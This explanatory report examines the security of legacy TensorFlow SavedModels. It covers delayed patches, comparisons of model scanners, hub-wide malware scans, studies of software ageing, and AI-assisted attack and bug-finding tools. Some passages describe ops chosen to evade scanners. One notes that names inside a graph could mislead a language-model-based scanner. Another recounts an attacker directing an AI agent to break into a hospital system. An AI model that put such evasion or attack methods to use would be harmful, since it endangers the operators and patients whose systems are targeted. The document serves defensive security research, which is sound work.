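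### How long a fix takes to reach a server

A fix in TensorFlow's source code has to get through several stages before it protects an old prediction server:

1. Google publishes a TensorFlow release that contains the fix.
2. Google publishes a TensorFlow Serving release built on that version, which for 2.20 took about eight months.
3. If the operator uses a container from a cloud provider, the provider updates it. AWS and Google Cloud have stopped doing this for their standard TensorFlow containers.
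4. The operator tests the new version and replaces the running server.

Any of these can fail, but the last probably fails most often. In December 2023, Dependabot, a tool that proposes software updates on GitHub, offered one project the update from TensorFlow 2.11.0 to 2.11.1. It was a small update within the same version series, but the owner didn't accept it until May 2025, seventeen months later. Google had stopped supporting 2.11 two years before that. Another project never accepted an update from 2.7.2, and Dependabot's proposal stayed open for more than two years.

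These may be hobby projects, and their owners may no longer run the code, but the projects show that an automatic reminder isn't enough to get a fix installed. ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow* also lists a proposal to update a project from version 2.7.0 to 2.21.0, so at least one project still specified a version from 2021 when 2.21 came out in March 2026.

Some operators may not get a reminder. In August 2026, the newest entries in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* were from 2024. A company that relied only on that list would not have known about CVE-2026-2492.

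### TensorFlow 2.10 on Windows

TensorFlow 2.10, from September 2022, is the last version that can use a graphics processor (GPU) directly on Windows. GPUs make training much faster, so Windows users have a strong reason to stay on that version.

From 2.11 onwards, these users have to install TensorFlow in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, or use the CPU version, to which they can add a plugin from the TensorFlow-DirectML project. Moving to WSL2 can be simple for one developer on a laptop, but it is harder for a factory or laboratory whose model is part of a larger Windows program or whose IT department doesn't allow WSL2.

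Google released its last patch for TensorFlow 2.10 on 16 November 2022. Four months later, Google published 21 more CVEs and fixed them in 2.11.1 and 2.12.0. Two of them scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and one of those two could let an attacker crash TensorFlow or run code on the machine. Most of the CVE records list every version before 2.11.1 as vulnerable, including 2.10.

The scores overstate the danger for some users. The other flaw with a score of 9.8 is in `AvgPoolGrad`, an op used in training, so a program that only makes predictions would not normally run it. An attacker may also need to control the graph or unusual settings that ordinary users can't change. But the owner of an old system would have to check this for each flaw, and few would have the time or expertise.

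Someone who stays on TensorFlow 2.10 also has to stay on an unsupported version of Python. TensorFlow 2.10 doesn't work with Python versions newer than 3.10, and Python's developers planned to end security fixes for 3.10 in October 2026.

SavedModel files rarely prevent a company from upgrading TensorFlow. A model saved with 2.10 should load in 2.21 under TensorFlow's compatibility promise, and many models make predictions quickly enough without a GPU. A company can keep 2.10 on an isolated machine for training and run the finished model on a current version.

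### Staying on a supported version

Google still patches current versions of TensorFlow. It fixed both recent vulnerabilities, has publicly committed to further fixes and has not announced when they will end. Slower releases also make it easier to keep up, because companies now have to upgrade about twice a year instead of four times. Operators of TensorFlow Serving, however, get the same fixes months later.

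TensorFlow versions older than the newest release now almost never get patches, even if they are less than a year old. Debian may provide some fixes to its users, and companies with C++ developers can apply Google's fixes to their own copy. Everyone else has to upgrade or make sure that an attacker can't reach the system. A company that last updated TensorFlow in 2022 gains nothing from Google's new resources until it does one or the other.

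## Do scanners and researchers still check SavedModels, and what have they found?

Several scanners still check SavedModels, though they handle pickle files much better, and researchers kept publishing new attacks on the format long after most of the field had left TensorFlow. Three large scans of public hubs found about 150 malicious models, but no scan confirmed a harmful TensorFlow graph. This is only slightly reassuring, because one scan's TensorFlow warnings were not followed up, another scan left out SavedModels, and the third included very few.

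### What the scanners look for

Most scanners are static, which means they read a model file without running it. For a pickle, a static scanner lists the Python functions the file would call and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. It can do the same with the ops in a SavedModel's graph. This is fast, but an op that reads files has the same name whether it reads a photo or a private key.

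Protect AI's *ModelScan* describes a free static scanner for pickle files, SavedModels and H5, an older Keras format. The scanner flags ops that read or write files. TensorFlow support is an optional extra that the basic install command leaves out. Anyone scanning a folder of mixed models should use the option that lists skipped files, because a clean result may not cover the SavedModels.

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared four static scanners with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs a model and monitors what it does. They used 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, all in pickle or pickle-based formats, and the four TensorFlow attacks that Zhu's group had published.

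| Tool | Malicious pickle-type models found, out of 41 | Result on the four TensorFlow attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | Warned about two, but also about harmless models with the same ops |
| PickleScan | 23 | Can't read SavedModels |
| Fickling | 33 | Can't read SavedModels |
| ModelAudit | 38 | Warned about all four, but also about harmless models with the same ops |
| ModelShield | 41 | Detected all four |

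ModelShield was bound to score perfectly on the 41 pickle-type models, because they were the ones it had found. In a separate check of 10,000 models, the static scanners raised a total of 565 warnings. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and confirmed eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had found. That is about 70 warnings for every malicious model, and a busy team could easily start to ignore them.

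Ali and Case gave ModelScan and ModelAudit no credit for their warnings about the TensorFlow attacks. That is fair for ModelAudit, because it flagged ops that save and load weights, which nearly every SavedModel contains. It is a little harsh on ModelScan, which flagged ops that contact another machine. Few models need to do that, so the warning would give a user good reason to look more closely.

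Promptfoo's *Model Scanning* lists SavedModel among the more than 30 formats ModelAudit supports. The test shows that such a list is weak evidence of how well a scanner detects malicious files.

#### Commercial scanners

JFrog decompiles each SavedModel and examines the paths that its file ops use. This helps distinguish a model that reads an image the user chooses from one that always reads the machine's list of users.

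Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes a scanner that warns about standard TensorFlow ops known to be risky, such as those that write files. Ops that only read files go in a milder category, "potentially suspicious". The company says the scanner also warns about custom ops, which are not part of TensorFlow, because they could run any code. A SavedModel doesn't include a custom op's compiled code, which the user has to install separately, so the warning is a good reason to ask where that code comes from.

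These descriptions do not include detection rates, so they show what the companies look for but not how often they find it.

#### A manual check that needs care

JFrog also publishes a short script that it presents as a safe way to check a SavedModel by hand. But the script loads the model with TensorFlow before it lists any ops, and loading can run content from the file.

The script also has a bug in the line that should print a suspicious op. That line uses an undefined variable, so the script crashes at the first file op it finds. Anyone who uses the script should fix that line and run the script in a sandbox.

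### Attacks that avoid the obvious ops

An attacker who knows that scanners search for file ops will look for other ops that can do the same job. Zhu and colleagues searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for them by identifying the functions that persist in a saved model, then using a large language model to work out what each one can do. They used 20 of the 1,083 functions to build their four attacks. An attacker may be able to abuse more, since these 20 were only the ones needed for the demonstrations.

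The researchers tested the attacks against Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan, none of which detected any of them. They reported this to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan's developers. In the later test by Ali and Case, ModelScan warned about two of the four attacks. Its developers may have added a rule after the report, or the two groups may have counted warnings differently.

Nabeel and Starov (2025), a separate team at Palo Alto Networks, reached a similar conclusion in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*. They argued that TensorFlow's ordinary file ops are too conspicuous for a careful attacker. Ops meant for debugging, printing or reading datasets can also access files or a network, and scanners are less likely to have rules for them. They presented the work at a conference in Berlin in September 2025, and a public version followed in January 2026.

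The researchers had an AI agent search the source code of TensorFlow 2.18.0. The agent could identify functions that persist in a saved model, assess whether each could read or write files or send or receive data, look up the official documentation and search the web. The researchers checked its findings by hand and listed seven examples. They did not give a total, so the number they found can't be compared with the 1,083 functions in the earlier study.

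Their two demonstration attacks are less convincing because both call an ordinary Python function partway through the graph, and a SavedModel does not preserve the op for that, as HiddenLayer had already reported. As published, the attacks would probably fail on a victim's machine. The four attacks from Zhu's group don't have this weakness, since two other teams have run them successfully.

#### Proposed ways to detect them

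Zhu and colleagues proposed searching the graph for ops that an attacker could exploit and inspecting the file paths and network addresses those ops use. This should cause fewer false alarms than a list of forbidden ops. But a graph can build a path while it runs, and then the full path never appears in the file.

Nabeel and Starov proposed a second check for models that pass an ordinary scanner:

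1. A program extracts the graph and gives it to a language model.
2. The language model identifies every op that could read or write a file, or send or receive data.
3. It looks for suspicious sequences, such as listing a folder, reading a file from it and sending the contents elsewhere.
4. It decides whether the model is malicious and explains why.

Checking sequences of operations makes sense because a single file operation is often harmless, but a chain that ends in a network connection rarely is. However, the paper does not report how many attacks this method catches or how often it raises false alarms. An attacker also controls the names and text inside the graph and could use them to mislead the language model. The extraction step loads the SavedModel, so it should run in a sandbox.

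#### A gap in ModelScan

Researchers were still finding gaps in scanners' SavedModel checks in 2026. A Hugging Face page titled *PoC* ("proof of concept") offers test SavedModels that ModelScan 0.8.8 fails to flag. They were built with TensorFlow 2.21, so they date from March 2026 or later. Their creator reported the gap through Huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software.

Nabeel and Starov had listed the op involved months earlier. But the test used a basic installation of ModelScan with default settings, so the result might differ with the TensorFlow extra installed. The page describes the problem as a missed detection, not as a way to run code.

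### Running a model to see what it does

A dynamic scanner runs the model in isolation and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another machine. It doesn't need to recognise the op an attacker used, because any op that reads a private key has to make a system call.

Digregorio and colleagues built RE-MOAT, a dynamic scanner based on the idea that harmless models behave very similarly. They generated 600 harmless models, including 100 SavedModels, and recorded what these and about 1,000 models from Hugging Face did when run. After checking the results by hand, they wrote a short list of normal actions for each library and phase. RE-MOAT flags any model that does something not on the list.

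It caught all four attacks from Zhu's group. The test was fair because the researchers finished the lists before they tried any malicious models.

RE-MOAT monitors Keras models during both loading and inference, but TensorFlow models only during inference. It could therefore miss a SavedModel that causes harm while loading. Digregorio's group estimates that an experienced analyst can add both phases for a completely new library in one or two working days, so this gap should be quick to close.

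ModelShield also covers both phases for SavedModels, but it takes the opposite approach and looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. In one pattern, a program opens and reads a file of login keys, then connects to an outside address and sends about as much data as it read. Looking for these patterns is more selective than RE-MOAT's method. ModelShield raised no false alarms in a test on 252 harmless models.

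It missed 37 of the 84 models labelled malicious in the same test. Most of these did no real damage; for example, some only printed a message or crashed. All the models in the test were pickle files, so the test did not measure a false alarm rate for SavedModels.

ModelShield also detected all four TensorFlow attacks, but this is weaker evidence than RE-MOAT's result. Ali and Case based its patterns on malicious models and techniques that others had already reported, which may have included these attacks.

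Both tools can report only what a model does during the scan. ModelShield, for example, gives an image model a random picture. HiddenLayer's test model leaked a file only when it received particular images, so it would probably behave normally during the scan and cause harm later.

### The 2024 scan of Hugging Face

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), the largest and oldest of the three scans, examined 705,991 model repositories from Hugging Face with a tool called MalHug. MalHug ran for more than three months on a copy of the site kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and found 91 malicious models. Of these, 76 were pickle files or close variants, and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

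It also found 35 uses of risky TensorFlow ops but did not classify any of those models as malicious. This looks like good news for SavedModels, and a simple calculation seems to support it:

1. The scan found 335,893 PyTorch models and 26,696 models in other pickle-based formats, or 362,589 in total.
2. The 76 malicious ones are 0.021% of that total, or about one in 4,800.
3. There were 16,395 models in TensorFlow formats, 2.49% of the models counted. At the same rate, about 3.4 of them would be malicious.
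4. If malicious models turn up independently of each other, the chance of finding none when the expected number is 3.4 is about 3%.

On these figures, TensorFlow models were probably less likely than pickle files to be malicious, but several problems with the data make this conclusion unreliable.

#### The unexamined warnings

The most serious problem is that Zhao and colleagues may never have investigated the 35 warnings. They write in their method description that they did not analyse models with such warnings further, because TensorFlow ops can't directly run system commands. Elsewhere they write that the 35 cases would be inspected further, but they report no result.

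Their reason for stopping is unsound. Zhu's group later published attacks showing that a graph can write a file which another program then runs. If just four of the 35 warnings came from separate malicious models, TensorFlow would have a higher rate of malicious models than pickle.

The search was also narrow. The published procedure lists only two risky functions, one that reads files and one that writes them, so it would have missed an attack that used the less obvious ops.

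#### How many were SavedModels?

The figure of 16,395 covers files with the extensions `.pb`, `.tflite` and `.ckpt`. A SavedModel contains a `.pb` file, but `.tflite` is a format for phones and other small devices, and both TensorFlow and PyTorch users save weights as `.ckpt` files. Zhao's group also lists `.pb` under Keras, so the two categories overlap.

The true number of SavedModels could therefore be much lower, which would change the result a lot. If only a quarter of the 16,395 were SavedModels, the expected number of malicious ones would be about 0.9, and the chance of finding none would be 42%.

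#### Uploads by the same people

The 3% figure also depends on each malicious model being a separate event, but a single account had uploaded ten malicious models. If a few people upload most of the malicious files and happen to prefer pickle, finding none in TensorFlow formats is less surprising than 3% implies.

#### Lambda layers inside SavedModels

Some of the 15 malicious Keras models may have been SavedModels. MalHug checked both SavedModels and H5 files for Lambda layers, and Zhao's group does not give separate results for the two formats.

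Fifteen of the 17,739 Keras models were malicious, a rate of 0.085%, which is about four times the rate for pickle. The numbers are small, and the file types overlap here too, but attackers were clearly willing to target Keras users.

Overall, the 2024 scan gives good evidence that attackers used pickle and Lambda layers. It is weak evidence that they left TensorFlow graphs alone.

### What newer scans add

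| Scan | Models examined | Malicious models | TensorFlow coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 repositories on Hugging Face by July 2024 | 91 | 35 risky ops found, with no reported follow-up |
| Digregorio and colleagues | 77,974 files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 | No SavedModels |
| Ali and Case | 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 41 | 0.8% of models used TensorFlow or Keras |

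Digregorio and colleagues chose PyTorch and Keras files for their large scan and ran only the loading phase. All 23 files that RE-MOAT flagged were malicious, which is an excellent result for the tool, but the scan doesn't show how common malicious SavedModels are.

Ali and Case's scan included SavedModels, but TensorFlow and Keras models together made up only 0.8% of the 145,000 models, or about 1,160. Overall, 0.028% of models were malicious. If TensorFlow and Keras models were as likely to be malicious as the rest, the 1,160 would contain about 0.3 malicious models on average, and there would be a 72% chance of finding none.

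ModelShield would probably also have missed a Lambda layer in an old SavedModel. Its TensorFlow setup used Keras 3.5, and the normal loading command in Keras 3 doesn't open SavedModels, so Python code hidden in the layer would not have run.

#### The clean result for Kaggle

The 145,000 models included 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from the Chinese hub ModelScope, and 10,000 from Kaggle. All 41 malicious models were on Hugging Face. At Hugging Face's rate, Kaggle's 10,000 models would have contained about four malicious ones.

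Kaggle may be safer, but a more ordinary explanation is that people testing scanners had little reason to upload their files there. Hugging Face has several scanners to test, while Kaggle documents none. More than half of the 41 models came from four accounts, and about three quarters have "bypass" or "poc" in their names, so most were evidently attempts to show that a file could get past a scanner.

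### Has anyone used a SavedModel against a real victim?

None of the three scans confirmed an attack through a TensorFlow graph. Researchers built the known examples to demonstrate the danger or to test scanners. Some are on public hubs, including the test SavedModels for ModelScan, which people need permission to download. Anyone who counts SavedModels with dangerous ops in a future scan could therefore mistake these examples for attacks.

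Ali and Case classed two of their 41 models as real malware, and both were PyTorch files rather than SavedModels. One was presented as a version of the language model Qwen2 and opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. It was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield detected it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it to outside servers.

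The researchers continued the Hugging Face scan until 19 August 2026, covering 224,164 models, and found 105 more malicious ones. They classed two of these as real malware as well. One had 126 downloads when ModelShield detected it, within an hour of its upload. Automated systems download many new models, so download counts don't show how many people ran the files.

Attackers on a public hub have good reasons to prefer pickle to SavedModel. A pickle attack is easier to build and usually takes effect sooner, and far more people download PyTorch models.

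These reasons matter much less to an intruder who has already reached a company's model storage. If the company's server loads only SavedModels, the intruder has to use one.

### Has research moved to pickle and Keras?

Most research now focuses on pickle. Of the 29 attack variants that Ali and Case used to test scanners, 25 used pickle or related formats and four used TensorFlow. Recent research tools such as PickleBall and DynaHug don't cover SavedModels. This focus is sensible because researchers have limited time and the confirmed malware is in pickle files.

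Researchers are also examining Keras. Digregorio and colleagues searched for published flaws that let a PyTorch or Keras model harm the machine running it, and found seven in Keras and one in PyTorch. Six of the Keras flaws have CVE numbers from 2025.

Some of this work also protects people who use SavedModels. While developing RE-MOAT, Digregorio's group came across behaviour matching the TFSMLayer flaw, CVE-2026-1462, before the flaw was public. They reported it to the Keras team, which already knew about it. Researchers can therefore find SavedModel attacks without looking for them, as long as a newer library still uses the format.

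The scanner makers JFrog and Palo Alto Networks also still check SavedModels for harmful ops, though JFrog calls the format "legacy" and one Palo Alto Networks page describes it as deprecated in Keras 3. Existing rules take little work to keep but more to update, because somebody has to test them against each new trick.

Research on SavedModels continues, but it depends on a few teams and very little test material. RE-MOAT and ModelShield were tested on the same four attacks from Zhu's group, so a tool could do well on those and still miss other kinds.

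Scanner makers also need a large collection of real SavedModels, including old ones, to measure false alarms. The 100 SavedModels that Digregorio's group generated are useful for learning what TensorFlow normally does, but they are unlikely to include all the unusual behavior that companies have built into their models over the years, such as reading a word list from a shared drive.

### What public hubs can't show about private models

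A scan of a public hub doesn't cover a company's own storage, so it misses models that the company built itself, models that came inside a supplier's product and files that an intruder replaced after the download. Ali and Case, like Digregorio's group, assume that the attacker has no prior access to the victim's system, so their results measure the danger from strangers' uploads, not how often intruders replace models.

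The scans also missed many of the older public SavedModels. Two covered only Hugging Face, and the third covered only models uploaded in spring 2026. None checked the more than 2,300 models from TensorFlow Hub, which one team could scan in a few days.

Companies could check their own models, but the usual advice does little for legacy SavedModels. Protect AI recommends scanning a model before anyone starts to work with it, after training, and before deployment. A model that went into service in 2020 went through all three stages before ModelScan existed. Unless someone changes the model, it won't go through any of them again, so it will be scanned only if the company decides to do it outside those stages.

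ModelShield takes an average of 18 seconds to check a model, so a company with 500 SavedModels could check them all in about two and a half hours, plus the time to set up the tool and look into any warnings. A static scan would be several times faster.

A company also has an advantage over a public hub because it often knows what its models are supposed to do. A hub can't easily tell whether a stranger's model has a good reason to write files. The team that runs a fraud detection model can ask why the model writes to disk, and compare its ops with those in an earlier copy or a fresh export from the source code.

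Companies rarely publish the results of such checks. Even a few large companies could help by reporting how many SavedModels they scanned, how old the files were and how many contained ops that nobody could explain. They would not have to reveal anything about the models themselves.

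## Does software become safer or more dangerous as fewer people use it?

When fewer people use a program, the total number of attacks on it will probably fall, but each copy still in service can become easier to attack. Studies of ageing software suggest that old code gets safer if people keep repairing it and users install the repairs. For SavedModels, the result depends mostly on how quickly companies retire old models and how quickly each remaining one becomes more dangerous. AI tools make this harder to predict because they reduce the work needed to attack old systems, but also the work needed to check or replace them.

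### The case that the risk shrinks

1. When fewer people download SavedModels, a malicious one on a hub reaches fewer victims.
2. An attacker has to learn TensorFlow's ops and build a graph that works, and this costs the same however many victims there are.
3. Criminals who attack strangers for profit choose whatever pays best for the effort.
4. As the number of possible victims falls, the expected gain eventually drops below the cost, and these criminals attack something else.

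An attack is profitable if *N* × *g* > *C*, where *N* is the number of systems the attacker can reach, *g* is the average gain from each, and *C* is the cost of developing the attack. Once *N* falls below *C*/*g*, attacks for profit should stop, so the risk could fall faster than the use of TensorFlow. The scans of public hubs fit this argument, since the confirmed malware was in PyTorch files.

The third step is the weak point. An intruder who wants one particular hospital's records doesn't care how popular its software is. If the hospital's server loads SavedModels, *N* is only 1, but *g* may be very large. The cost in the second step is also lower than it looks, because Zhu's group has already published four working attacks.

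### The case that the risk persists

1. A prediction server can run for years after the people who understood it have left.
2. Those people also installed updates and noticed odd behaviour, so these checks lapse when they go.
3. Researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in the software around the model, and new ways to abuse its graph.
4. An intruder with a particular target needs only one neglected server.

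On this view, the danger of each remaining system rises even if few attackers take any interest in TensorFlow.

People who think the risk is shrinking can reply that a weakness harms nobody until someone attacks it. An intruder who can write to a company's model storage may also have easier ways to steal its data. And neglect doesn't change the main danger of a SavedModel, which is that its graph may be malicious, because patches never prevented that. The danger can grow only for other reasons, such as unpatched servers, forgotten write permissions and better tools for attackers. A company can remove much of this danger by isolating the server.

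The arguments mostly concern different sets of files, since the shrinking-risk argument is strong for new SavedModels and the persistence argument is strong for existing ones.

### What happened to OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested whether software gets safer with age. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, then searched old source code to find which of 15 versions introduced each one.

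Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the earliest version. The old code wasn't unusually bad for its size, since at least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a bigger drop than chance would easily explain.

Progress was slow, though. Half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. A statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end, which would leave about 42 in the code.

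OpenBSD is close to a best case because its developers were actively looking for flaws. Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter note that three of the four systems in that study showed no convincing decline in that rate.

They also warn that the number of reports depends on how hard people look for flaws, which they could not measure. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A falling count can therefore mean fewer flaws or fewer people working on them, and the sudden stop in TensorFlow's CVEs could mean either.

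A longer study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports the main result. Shi, Zou and colleagues analysed 263 OpenBSD flaws from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. Both programs became safer, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

Shi's group also distinguishes the date developers release a patch from the date a particular user installs it. The installation date is the one that matters for a legacy SavedModel, but they had no data on it.

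### The quiet period after a release

If the easiest flaws were found first, reports would come quickly after a release and then slow down. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, using more than 30,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and early 2008.

In 431 releases (62%), the wait for the first reported flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and in the median release it was 1.54 times as long as the wait that followed. Of the first flaws, 77% also affected earlier versions, where nobody had reported them. Clark and colleagues concluded that, early in a release's life, attackers' familiarity with a program matters more than the quality of its code.

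The effect is modest. The first wait was longer 62% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the waits were random. Researchers also tend to report several related flaws together, which would shorten the second wait even if attackers had learned nothing.

The study is a reason not to treat a lack of reported flaws in TensorFlow as evidence of safety, because the new releases it examined contained plenty of flaws during their quiet periods. Given the 77% figure, a flaw found in the newest TensorFlow may well exist in older versions too. Attackers can use the published fix to find it, and Google now almost never patches those versions.

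As fewer people learn TensorFlow, fewer attackers will know it well, and old software might go through a second quiet period. Clark's group studied only popular software, so their data can't show whether this happens.

### Abandoned packages

Studies of abandoned packages are closer to TensorFlow's situation. *MALTA* (2026), a paper on measuring abandonment, cites research on npm, the main source of JavaScript libraries, in which 15% of the packages studied became abandoned within six years. It also cites a survey in which developers' two most common reasons for archiving their projects were that alternatives had overtaken the project or that it had evolved into a successor. Researchers and model publishers have left TensorFlow for alternatives too, but Google still maintains it.

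Old versions can stay in use because other software requires them. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined the stated requirements of 378,573 Python packages and found that 4,655 (1.2%) required a version of another package that had a known vulnerability, and another 141,044 (37%) allowed one. The smaller figure better measures how many packages keep their users on vulnerable versions, because an installer normally picks the newest version that the requirements allow.

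The closest parallel to old model links is in CocoaPods, a system that developers use to add libraries to iPhone apps. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) examined the 83,632 GitHub repositories that CocoaPods libraries referred to and found 5,056 (6%) under abandoned names that an outsider might be able to take over. It found no app with such a link that specified the library's hash as protection. Old TensorFlow Hub links would have the same weakness if Kaggle reissued an abandoned publisher name.

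These studies count opportunities for an attack. They are good evidence that neglect leaves software vulnerable, but they can't show how often attackers exploit it.

Advance notice from maintainers is one remedy, and *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) cites research that recommends it. Google gave users some notice when it announced its plans for TensorFlow in March 2026. But the people who most need notice no longer follow TensorFlow or don't know they run it.

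### What carries over to model files

The OpenBSD result applies to TensorFlow itself, provided that Google keeps fixing it and operators keep upgrading. It doesn't apply to a SavedModel, because developers repair an operating system piece by piece, whereas a SavedModel normally stays unchanged until someone replaces it.

Long use is also weaker evidence of safety for a model file than for ordinary code. The more users there are, the sooner one of them is likely to find and report an accidental bug. But a harmful op triggered only by a particular input can go unnoticed by all of them, so five years of normal predictions don't rule out a malicious graph.

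Nobody can have added a new attack to an unchanged file. A company that recorded a model's hashes in 2020 can confirm in seconds that the files haven't changed, and then only has to worry about what they originally contained. It can also scan the same files again with a better tool. In this respect, a model's age helps the defender, as long as somebody does the check.

### How fast does the stock have to shrink?

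A small example shows how the two arguments fit together. All its numbers are invented. Suppose companies have 5,000 SavedModels in service and brought in 1,000 of them during the past year. Inflow halves every year, so they add 500 next year, and they retire 15% of the existing stock each year. The stock at the end of a year is then 0.85 times the previous stock, plus that year's inflow:

| Year | Old models kept | New models | Stock at the end |
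|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 4,250 | 500 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 4,038 | 250 | 4,288 |
| 3 | 3,644 | 125 | 3,769 |
| 4 | 3,204 | 63 | 3,266 |
| 5 | 2,776 | 31 | 2,808 |

(Some rows are off by one because of rounding.)

After five years, the rate at which new models are added is down 97%, but the total number of models is down only 44%. Someone who looked only at new models would think the problem had almost disappeared.

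The total yearly risk is the number of models multiplied by their average yearly risk. When the number of models falls from 5,000 to 2,808 over five years, the total stays the same if the average risk rises by a factor of 1.78, or about 12% a year. If the average rises by more than that, the total grows even though there are fewer models.

The result depends heavily on the retirement rate:

| Models retired each year | Stock after five years | Change in stock | Rise in average risk that cancels the fall | Same rise per year |
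|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,694 | −6% | 1.07 times | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3,652 | −27% | 1.37 times | 6.5% |
| 15% | 2,808 | −44% | 1.78 times | 12% |
| 30% | 1,182 | −76% | 4.23 times | 33% |
| 50% | 313 | −94% | 16 times | 74% |

At a 5% retirement rate, the stock of models grows to 5,250 in the first year, and a tiny increase in risk per model would outweigh its later fall. At 50%, the risk per model would have to rise 16-fold to do the same. Nobody has published the real retirement rate, so it is one of the most useful numbers cloud providers could release.

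The average risk per model can also rise without any model becoming more dangerous, because well-run companies may retire their models first and leave the neglected ones behind. This can't increase the total risk, because retiring a model never adds any. The total grows only if the remaining models become easier or more attractive to attack, or if newly added models are unusually dangerous.

The factor of 1.78 also leaves out the risk that a new model causes an incident when it arrives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 new models causes an incident on arrival, and one in 5,000 old models causes one each year. At the start, each group causes one incident a year. After five years, new models cause 0.03 incidents a year and old ones 0.56, so the total has fallen by 70%. The yearly risk per old model would have to rise about 3.5 times to bring the total back to two. TensorFlow's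 decline can therefore reduce the overall risk even while the risk from old models grows.

### AI tools for attackers

The argument that risk shrinks as use declines depends on attacks being expensive to develop. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack costs $50,000 to develop and earns an average of $20 per reachable system. The attacker profits only by reaching more than 2,500 systems. If AI tools cut the development cost to $1,000, that threshold falls to 50. Cheaper attacks could therefore make a rare format worth attacking again.

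The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes how attackers combine cheap open models with software built for authorised security testing. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent the target and asked it to find a way in. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries.

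The attackers used known weaknesses, which neglected systems tend to have. The NCSC warned that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now "be found in minutes" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Old prediction servers may have escaped attack partly because nobody looked for them, and that protection is getting weaker.

The evidence is very recent. Three weeks before the NCSC's report, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The press accounts of the November report give no number for the increase and don't mention SavedModels. They also describe attacks on internet-facing systems, while most TensorFlow servers probably sit behind other machines. An intruder's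 agent would have to get past those machines first, but could then search the company's storage for models much faster than a person could.

The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Easy detection does little to protect a server that nobody monitors.

### AI-found bugs in TensorFlow

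AI tools can also find bugs for the people who fix them, and have already found some in TensorFlow. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes FUEL, a testing tool in which one language model studies the results of the last test and another writes the next one. Each test is a small AI model, which FUEL runs both step by step and through a compiler to look for differences.

| Library | Bugs reported | Confirmed by developers | Fixed |
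|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 98 | 87 | 53 |
| TensorFlow | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The experiment cost about $41, or 39 cents per bug. At that price, lack of money is a poor reason not to test TensorFlow, and attackers can afford to test it too.

When researchers tested each library for 24 hours, FUEL found eight bugs in PyTorch and two in TensorFlow. TensorFlow's lower count doesn't mean it has fewer bugs. The researchers also ran additional experiments on PyTorch because its developers confirm and fix problems faster. Slow responses can drive researchers away and further reduce security attention.

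The missing fixes are more worrying. If TensorFlow's developers had fixed confirmed bugs at PyTorch's rate of 61%, the chance that they would have fixed none of the six is about 0.4%. But the researchers counted a bug as fixed only if a merged code change was linked to its report, so they could have missed fixes made another way. The two projects' bugs may also have differed in importance.

One of the six became CVE-2025-55559, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. A model with a particular setting in an image-processing layer runs normally step by step but fails when compiled, which could let an attacker take a service offline. The score looks high, because the attacker would need some control over the model's settings and the paper doesn't describe any data theft.

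*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes TransFuzz, a tool that uses old bug reports to find new bugs. It takes a known bug in one function, looks for functions that do a similar job, and has a language model write tests for the same mistake in them. Of the 79 new bugs it found, 56 were in PyTorch and the other 23 were crashes in TensorFlow and MindSpore, a library from Huawei. Twelve of the 79 received CVEs.

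Of the PyTorch bugs that gave wrong results without a crash, 74% had existed for more than three years. If such bugs can survive that long in the most popular library, many probably remain in TensorFlow, where fewer people are looking for them. TensorFlow's long record of past bugs also gives both attackers and defenders plenty of material for finding new ones with a tool like TransFuzz.

### AI tools for audits and migration

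AI can also make it easier for a company to inspect its own code. *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (Help Net Security) describes a tool from Mandiant, Google's security company, that found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days. Mandiant was investigating the theft of a company's source code. The thieves could have searched the same code with a similar tool, so the company had to find and fix the flaws before the thieves used them.

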